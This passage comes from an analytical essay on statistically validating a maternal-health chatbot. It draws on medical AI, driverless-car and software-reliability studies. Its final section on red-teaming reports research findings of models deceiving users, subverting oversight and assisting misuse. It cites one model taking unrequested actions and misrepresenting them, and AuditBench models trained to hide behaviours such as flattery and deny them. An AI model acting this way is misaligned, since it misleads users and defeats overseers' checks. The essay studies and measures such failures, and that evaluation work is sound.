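Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their conclusion to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables take a small set of discrete values. The assistant meets neither condition, because a conversation is a sequence of events and its wording is not limited to a small set of values. The usual remedy for variables with many values is to divide the values into classes and assume that the software treats all values in a class alike. For the assistant, this would mean assuming that all descriptions of heavy bleeding in Yoruba are equally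 easy to recognise, when the developer needs to find out whether they are.

### Why the rule may not hold for learned models

Few factors matter in ordinary code because a programmer writes conditions such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and any faulty instructions under that condition run only when both parts are true. A neural network's output depends on a very large number of numerical weights, adjusted in training to fit a large volume of data, rather than on conditions like these.

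Aviation engineers test critical code by checking that each condition in it independently affects the decision. NIST considers this difficult or impossible for neural networks and calls testing autonomous systems that contain them an unsolved problem. One of its examples is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which involved a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Testing every combination of three factors could have missed this.

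NIST nonetheless recommends the same approach for such systems, with combinations of five to seven factors. Some evidence supports this. In experiments with automated driving that NIST cites, Klück and colleagues (2023) found every type of fault on their list by covering triples, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment. For the assistant, however, covering combinations of five already requires testing at least half of the 30,000 contexts, and the six listed factors leave out the wording.

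In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured how well results for one or two factors predict results for three or four. They took four trained image models and one trained text model and altered the inputs in several ways at once. The text model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and the alterations included typos and synonyms. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each (one level being no alteration) gave 216 combinations. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the results from the 91 combinations with at most two alterations, then had it predict the other 125. They also ran all 216 to check the predictions.

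The predictions were fairly good, with an overall error below 7% and more than 90% of the estimates within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although that count includes the combinations used for training. The error reached about 11 points where all three alterations were at their stronger levels. So even for learned models, behaviour under a few factors does help predict behaviour under more of them.

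But this precision is far too low for a critical requirement. The pregnancy assistant may miss at most 0.1% of danger-sign messages, and an estimate that is off by 10 percentage points can't distinguish that rate from one a hundred times as high. Arif and colleagues estimate average accuracy. A developer could use their method to find the worst areas and test those more heavily, but it can't show that failures in untested areas are rare enough.

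### When the right answer depends on the place

All of these methods also need a list of the factors that matter. NIST researchers have tried to use combinatorial measures to predict how a model trained on one data set will perform on another (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*). In several older medical systems, though, the problem came from something a list of inputs could easily omit.

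IBM's Watson for Oncology gave cancer treatment advice that relied on US protocols. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects some of the results from hospitals in several countries that compared its suggestions with their own doctors' choices. For breast cancer, the two matched in 93% of cases in an Indian study, 79% in a Chinese one and 76% in a Thai one. The differences in Thailand were often due to regional guidelines, while those in China were mainly due to what patients could afford.

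A more recent review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found an even wider range of agreement for breast cancer, from 23.2% to 93%. Agreement was particularly low for metastatic disease in a Chinese study, partly because China had not yet approved one class of drugs that the system recommended. The advice may have been good for a patient in New York, but testing there would not have shown that a doctor in China couldn't follow it.

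Agreement also varies within a country, so the country alone doesn't describe the context precisely enough. For lung cancer, one Chinese study found 96.9% agreement, while *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found 73.3% at a Beijing hospital where all 165 patients had advanced disease. A breast cancer study listed in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* found a larger difference, with agreement for hormone treatment at 99.6% after surgery and 7% in advanced disease.

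These percentages measure how often Watson agreed with doctors, who can be wrong. The definition of agreement was also broad. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers could count either of the first two as a match. In another Chinese breast cancer study in the same review, total agreement was 69%, but the doctors had chosen a "recommended" treatment in only 25% of cases. The studies also covered different patients and years, so location alone does not explain the whole range. Whatever the reason for the differences, the figure from one hospital was a poor guide to whether a new hospital should use the system.

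The assistant has the same problem, because MATRI and Noora Health disagree about how urgently a woman should seek care when her baby moves less, even though both are in India. If a developer used one project's rules for the other's users, the model's answers would be wrong by the local standard even if it applied those rules perfectly.

### When the equipment and the patients differ

Google's eye-screening model looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in earlier studies it had performed about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examines its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses had often taken them in rooms they couldn't make dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Patients whose photographs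 were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, so the model's accuracy on clear photographs did not help them.

The US sepsis predictor involves differences between patients and between definitions. Epic, whose record systems many US hospitals use, built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital on adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019.

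Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* adds that the test covered 38,455 hospitalisations, that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and that 12% of its positive predictions were right.

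Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The analysis of 405,000 encounters therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis as recorded in billing codes, which was not quite what doctors wanted to know.

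The rest can't all be a matter of definition, because results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, and the lowest figure is slightly worse than guessing. A comparison of nine hospitals in one network, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers thought sepsis might be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

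Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had each tuned it beforehand. They compared the sites by finding the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

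| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, so the improvement carried over, but the alert thresholds did not. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer, and probably far fewer.

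Even the ranking in the table is hard to interpret. The median encounter lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, but most of a day at Michigan. Patients who soon go home are probably easy to recognise as not having sepsis, so having many of them would raise the AUROC. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory. To know how many of all its sepsis patients the model would catch, a hospital would have to count the excluded patients too.

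### How much carries over

A result from one context can still provide some evidence about another. Watson agreed with doctors on most lung cancer cases in India, Thailand and China. The second sepsis model was somewhat useful in all four health systems.

It is hard to know beforehand which differences between contexts matter. A tester could reasonably have expected the move from India to China to matter for Watson. It was less obvious that the stage of the disease would matter more than the country, or that an eye-screening programme's success would depend on window blinds. Even the alphabet can matter for text systems, as *Script Gap* found for Indian languages.

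A developer can still make sensible guesses about whether old results will apply in a new district. Before taking the assistant there, she could compare the district with those already tested: which languages women write in, how many send voice notes, how far the nearest clinic is, and which illnesses are common. If the new district differs on something that has caused trouble before, she should give the old results little weight. If it looks the same on everything she can think of, a smaller local test may be enough, but she should still run one. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study were all large and American and used the same software, yet they needed thresholds from 14 to 37. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each institution validate the model locally.

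### Contexts change after the test

A local test also goes out of date. Once China approved the drugs that Watson recommended, some of Watson's advice would become usable there without any change to the software. Correct advice can also become wrong within months when a guideline changes. After the assistant is tested, a clinic may close, or an outbreak may make fever in pregnancy far more dangerous.

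An increase in use can be enough to bring in new contexts. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei write that developers of large data systems are familiar with this problem. When use of an application suddenly increases, parts that have worked for months begin to fail, for example because new customers have combinations of data that never occurred before. An assistant that has answered 50,000 messages from one city without trouble may likewise fail when a national radio programme mentions it and people elsewhere start using it.

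Vadlamani and colleagues add that users may change their behaviour in response to a system's output. Suppose women notice that the assistant answers at once when a message contains the word "bleeding", and some start to use the word for lesser complaints. If the developer then makes the assistant give that word less weight, a woman with a real haemorrhage may get a slower or milder reply than the assistant gave in the original test. Monitoring can reveal some of these changes, but only after they have begun to affect real messages.

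Sometimes the system itself changes as people use it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it and soon repeated their offensive language. By then, people were talking to a somewhat different system from the one Microsoft had tested before the launch.

Most developers make such changes deliberately, by updating the model. Epic replaced the regression formula in its first sepsis model with a large set of decision trees in the second, so a hospital could not assume that its old alert threshold would work with the new scores. Someone who builds an assistant on another company's language model may have little control over when the model changes, because the supplier can withdraw the old version.

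An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse in one context. Suppose 90% of danger-sign messages are in English and 10% in Yoruba, and the old model misses 1 in 1,000 in each language. The new model misses 0.5 in 1,000 in English and 3 in 1,000 in Yoruba. The overall miss rate falls from 1 to 0.75 in 1,000, but the risk for Yoruba speakers triples.

The developer can resend the old test messages to the new model in an afternoon, but someone has to judge the new replies. With one reply for each of the 30,000 contexts and two minutes per reply, two midwives working full time need about six months if both judge every reply. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, they will not finish a round before the next replacement.

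## How many tests a low failure rate needs

To claim with 95% confidence that the assistant misses at most 1 in 1,000 danger-sign messages, the developer has to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. An assistant that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999 chance of handling one random danger-sign message correctly, and a 0.999^n chance of handling n of them correctly in a row. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 2,995.

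This is the reasoning behind a zero-failure test. To reject a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the number of tests n has to satisfy:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many tests. Only 2% of ordinary messages describe a danger sign, so the developer would have to go through about 150,000 messages to find 2,995 that do.

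### Permitting a few misses

A single miss fails a zero-failure test, so even a good assistant can fail it. An assistant that misses 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The developer can permit a few misses, but then the test has to be longer.

| Misses permitted | Danger-sign messages needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
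|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |

An assistant with half the allowed failure rate will probably fail all but the longest of these tests. To pass a test of practical length, an assistant needs a failure rate several times lower than the limit.

The developer has to choose the row before testing. Suppose she plans for no misses, gets one, and extends the test to 4,740 messages, hoping to see no more. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, instead of 5%.

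### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the test messages as independent random draws from the messages women will send. If a midwife writes 300 messages and a language model rewords each of them ten times, the developer has 3,000 messages but perhaps little more than 300 independent tests, because an assistant that misreads one version will often misread the others. Three hundred correct replies support a limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 100. Sending the same message many times shows how reliably the assistant handles that message, but the next woman's message may be harder.

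The test cases also have to be drawn from the same population as the cases the system will meet in deployment. Littlewood (2000) pointed out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that nobody could yet test a program with one selection of cases and calculate how reliable it would be with another.

Misses that the judges overlook also raise the number of tests needed. If the midwives overlook half of the misses, the developer needs 5,990 messages without an observed miss to make the same claim.

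The formula does not include the number of contexts, so a random sample of 2,995 real danger-sign messages supports a claim about the average miss rate whether the assistant has 2,000 contexts or 30 million. But the requirement sets a limit for each language, so two languages need 5,990 messages, 2,995 in each. If a tenth of the danger-sign messages are in Yoruba, the developer would have to search about 1.5 million messages from ordinary use to find 2,995 danger-sign messages in Yoruba.

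A separate claim for each of the 30,000 contexts in the expanded version would need about 90 million tests. At two minutes a reply, two midwives who each judged every reply would need about 1,500 years. Even then, about five of every 100 contexts with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass by luck. Separate claims for each of the 30 combinations of language and channel are more realistic. They would need about 90,000 messages, which the two midwives could judge in about a year and a half.

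### Failures that must almost never happen

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest for a safety-critical system. According to Littlewood, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had the same limit, but flight-control software may need a failure rate below one per billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure, which is more than 1.1 million years of testing with one copy. Ten copies would shorten the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but the systems cost so much that testers could rarely run more than ten. Showing with 95% confidence that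 the failure rate is this low, using a test with no failures, would take three times as long for any number of copies.

Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, then combining the versions' outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities, each of which is much easier to establish than the product.

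Using two models would greatly reduce the number of test messages the assistant needs. Suppose both models read every message and either one can trigger the urgent-care reply. If each misses at most 1 in 32 messages and their misses are independent, both will miss the same message at most about once in 1,000. A zero-failure test for a miss rate of 1 in 32 needs 95 messages.

The calculation fails if the same messages are hard for both models. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models that learned from similar text may well fail on the same messages too. Using two models may still be a good idea, but it doesn't shorten the test, because the developer still has to test the pair on 2,995 messages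 to find out how often both miss.

### Repairing faults and starting again

Developers usually repair the cause of each failure they find and then continue testing. If failures become rarer after each repair, developers may be tempted to extend the trend and claim the failure rate it predicts. Engineers have many statistical models for this, called reliability growth models.

Butler and Finelli applied one of them to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. According to the fitted trend, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 repairs. But the last bug would have to cause a failure before anyone could repair it, and it would do so only about once in 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000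 to 680,000 years.

Testing improves reliability slowly because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Each later fault is harder to find, and removing it improves the program less. In data that Littlewood cites from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running. He also followed the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

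Littlewood's more serious objection, which applies even to modest limits, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no bound on how much worse it makes the program. The trend before the repair gives no information about this. His conservative solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair.

If the assistant misses a danger sign in message 2,000 and the developer retrains the model, the 1,999 correct replies came from a different system, so she needs another 2,995 messages without a miss. This applies even to small changes, because retraining adjusts weights that affect the replies to every message, and even a new sentence in a model's instructions can change its behaviour on unrelated messages. Engineers can sometimes confine a change to ordinary code. When Noora Health's clinicians widened their rule on high blood pressure,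 for example, an engineer could check which other rules depended on it and keep the evidence for those that did not.

If the developer repairs the assistant and starts a new test after each failure, the assistant can eventually pass by chance. Even if every repair is useless and the assistant's failure rate stays exactly at the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing each new test, and a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14. The developer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

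### How far driverless cars have driven

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

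That test only puts an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate or proving a small improvement takes many more miles. The last column applies their formulas to the assistant.

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Misses by the assistant (1 per 1,000 danger-sign messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
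| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2,995 messages |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | about 96,000 messages |
| The rate is lower than this, when it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | about 124,000 messages |

Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes so many miles because the tester needs to see about 96 failures, and safer cars must drive farther to produce them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release.

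One reply is that a larger fleet can cover the miles sooner. Koopman did a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* when Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, provided 50,000 rides a week. At about five miles a ride, the 300 million miles in his calculation would have taken more than 20 years. But Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At the pace of those three months, 300 million miles would take about 18 months.

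The fleet has therefore driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The distance alone does not show that the fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers, because the calculation requires all those miles to be free of fatal crashes. Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven enough to get a statistically significant result. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely by location, and Koopman notes that newer cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old.

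### Injuries as evidence about deaths

Less severe crashes are more common, so the mileage supports stronger claims about them. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain.

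*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, meaning crashes that people would usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates.

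*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the evidence does not settle the question. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. The reply is convincing about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, but the question is still open for deaths alone. If serious injuries and deaths have similar causes, it would be surprising if cars with so few serious crashes killed more people than human drivers do. But driverless cars could have a rare kind of failure that is usually fatal, and a low injury rate would not rule it out.

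Small counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans, discussed in the newsletter Changing Lanes, put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident made up a third of the statistical case. If that means three crashes in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the drivers' rate, so the result is compatible with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous than the drivers. The report also compares Waymo with professional drivers in one city, while Waymo compares itself with all drivers in the areas where its cars operate.

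The developer of the assistant could also count less severe failures. Suppose that for every complete miss there are ten replies that mention urgent care too late or too weakly. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on misses would then correspond to a limit of 1 in 100 on weak replies, which takes only 299 messages to test. But the ratio of ten would have to hold in every language. In Yoruba, the assistant might completely misunderstand a message and reply about diet, so the developer could see few weak replies even if there were many misses.

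### New software and new roads

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It says that dividing them would weaken the statistics and that researchers commonly group versions this way. This is reasonable for estimating the whole fleet's effect on safety, but by Littlewood's conservative rule, the old miles provide little evidence about the latest release. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, similarly pointed out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles.

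This matters more for rarer harms. Suppose that Waymo replaced its software every month. Its cars now drive about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, would have about 11. A month of driving would therefore be enough to notice if a new release had lost most of that advantage. Deaths are so rare that each release would be replaced long before anyone could measure its death rate. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

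The record on Waymo's safety page also covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few freeway miles. Even a perfect record on surface streets would have been weak evidence about freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Sataua, three of them had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were controlling the traffic.

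Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted as crashes. A requirement never to enter a closed construction zone therefore needs its own test. The incidents also show why evidence gathered before a repair should not count for the repaired system. Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

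A more basic problem with growing the fleet is that about three people would die during the 275 million miles if the cars were only as safe as human drivers. In any test whose length is set by the rule n ≈ 3/p, a system exactly at its limit will fail about three times on average. If the developer tests the assistant on real messages and sends its replies unchecked, an assistant at the limit will miss about three women with danger signs during the test. Unprotected use may provide the only available evidence about very rare harms, but gathering it puts at risk the people the requirement was meant to protect.

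### Whether prior knowledge can replace tests

The zero-failure rule does not take into account what the developer knew before the test. She could include that knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, and might then need fewer tests.

If she knows nothing, there is almost no difference. If she regards every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 2,994 correct replies and no misses, she should be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, the assistant has only an even chance of handling the next 2,995 danger-sign messages without a miss. Littlewood, who had studied such failure-free records with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, called the claims that these records can support "fairly modest".

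Developers know something about an assistant's miss rate, but they can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial belief, such as a developer being 90% sure that the assistant misses at most 1 in 10,000. The method then makes the least favourable assumption that fits this belief. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad assistant is hardest to detect. Even under this assumption, 830 messages without a miss would make the developer 95% sure that the assistant meets the limit.

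She needed fewer tests only because she started out 90% sure that the assistant met its limit. If she had started out 95% sure, she would have needed no tests. If she had been only 10% sure, even 2,995 correct replies might have left her only 62% sure, because she would have thought the assistant was probably bad, and some bad assistants pass. Passing a zero-failure test at 95% confidence therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that the assistant meets its limit.

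A developer who has invested years in the assistant is not the best person to choose the starting figure. She could support it with the record of similar assistants if she counts the ones that failed, but a new kind of system may have no such record.

Prior knowledge helps least when the most testing is needed. A system that fails on average once in a billion hours is only about 1% more likely to run for ten thousand hours without a failure than one that fails once in a million hours. Anyone who is confident of the lower rate after such a test must have been almost as confident before it. That earlier confidence may be justified, for example by a mathematical proof about the design.

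### When running the tests is cheap

Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems, which receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. A flight controller, by contrast, receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a 10-hour flight. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per 10 hours, the expected time to the first failure is 1.1 million years when it is tested in real time. If it receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is 1.3 years. At one input a month, it is 16 days.

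They did not expect this to help much with the systems they studied. Flight controllers are fast, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Language models fit the exception much better than aircraft do, because a developer can generate thousands of replies at once, while a pregnant woman may write to the assistant a few times a week. A car company, by contrast, has to drive most of its miles in real time. If each reply takes two seconds and 1,000 copies of the model run in parallel, 2,995 replies take about six seconds, and the 90 million replies for all 30,000 contexts take about 50 hours.

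Suitable messages are hard to collect. If the assistant receives 50,000 messages a month, collecting 2,995 that describe a danger sign takes three months, and someone has to pick them out from the rest. If the developer uses a language model to do this, it may miss the same vague and misspelled messages that the assistant would miss, which would make the test too easy. Language models can also write millions of new messages, but a test on even 90 million of them would give a precise failure rate only for invented messages. Nobody knows how closely these resemble the messages that women will send.

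Stored messages have a great advantage over miles because the developer can reuse them. When she changes the model, the old verdicts no longer apply, but she can send it the same messages again. This works only as long as nobody uses the messages to improve the assistant. If she reads the failures and adjusts the instructions until those failures disappear, the assistant's next score on the messages will overstate how well it handles others. She needs to keep a set that the people who make the repairs never see, and to replace it once they have learned from its results.

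Judging the replies is the other bottleneck. The midwives need 100 hours each to judge 2,995 replies, which is feasible for one test but not after every update. A model judge could work through 90 million replies in days, but the developer would then need evidence of the judge's own error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the judge overlooks fewer than 1 miss in 10, she would have to give it 29 real misses and see it catch them all. An assistant with a failure rate at the limit produces 29 misses in about 29,000 danger-sign messages, and midwives would have to find them without the judge's help. The developer can write bad replies herself instead, but these may be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes.

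## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

In a zero-failure test, the developer sends each message once and records only whether the reply passed. Even after 2,995 passes, she doesn't know which messages the assistant nearly got wrong. To test against a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 danger-sign messages, which would take 25 years to collect at 1,000 a month.

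Researchers have tried to learn more from fewer tests by searching for failures, sampling from a version of the model that fails more often and correcting for the difference, and extrapolating from messages on which the model came close to failing.

### Searching for failures

Testers who search for failures, often called red teamers, write inputs they expect to be hard. For example, a midwife might describe heavy bleeding without using the word "blood", or mention it in the middle of a question about food. If the assistant misses the sign, the developer has a specific fault to fix. For a requirement that allows no failures, the developer might need only this kind of search.

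However, the assistant's requirement limits the rate of misses, and the midwife doesn't choose messages the way pregnant women do. Suppose she writes 500 difficult messages and the assistant misses 20 of them, or 4%. If one danger-sign message in ten is that difficult, these misses alone amount to 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. If only one in 10,000 is, they amount to 4 in a million, and the assistant may be well within its limit. The developer can't tell from the 20 misses which of these is true. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that an automated search of this kind "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

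Language models now do much of the searching for failures. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free tool called Petri. The tester writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction, and an auditor model plays it out with the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write messages, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts. In the first trial, with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, Petri brought out misbehaviour that included deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model.

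Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results for newer models. Two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judge models scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It would take an action nobody had requested, then misrepresent it when questioned.

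These scores are not failure rates. Anthropic warns that their absolute values depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Changing only the scenarios also changed the scores. After Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, the opportunities for misbehaviour came later and among more mundane material, and several models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative. Some of them had apparently missed or ignored the opportunity.

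Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model gets the same seed instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The developer of the assistant could likewise test each version on the midwife's 500 difficult messages. If one version misses 20 of them and the next misses 60, the developer has good reason to delay the update, even though neither result shows how many women's messages the assistant will miss.

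A search that finds no failures is fairly weak evidence that none exist. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* by training 56 models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri's default seed instructions lowered the rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%.

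Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that her model has such a behaviour, and suppose the investigator never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds nothing with the best tool, the chance falls to about 30%. If it finds nothing without the extra tool, the chance falls only to 39%. Even these figures overstate how much the investigator would help, because in the experiment it always gave ten guesses, and a real developer would not know which, if any, was right.

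Repeating the same search may not help much. Without extra tools, the investigator identified a behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, it identified "Animal Welfare" less often (37 runs) and excessive deference more often (41). A developer would therefore probably learn more from two different searches than from running one twice. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would presumably find more.

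The developer should search for obvious faults before she measures the failure rate, because any later repair would mean starting the 2,995 messages again.

### Importance sampling

Because the assistant chooses its words partly at random, the same message might get a good reply 9,999 times and a bad one the next time. A test that sends each message once will rarely produce the bad reply.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first took one reply per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then drew 10,000 replies at random.

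| Model | Requests with a harmful output, from one reply | Requests with at least one harmful output, from 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may be due to errors by the judge, which was also a model. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. But this judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its errors were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies. Its error rate would have to be nearly seven times as high to account for the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the increase is probably real.

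It takes too long to draw 10,000 replies to every test message. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing replies from a variant of the model that fails more often. Each failure then counts for less, according to how much more likely the variant was to produce it. The estimated failure probability for one message is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the k replies drawn from the variant, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives reply x with probability p(x), and the variant gives it with probability q(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is called the likelihood ratio, or the weight. Anyone who can run both models can calculate it exactly, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word parts.

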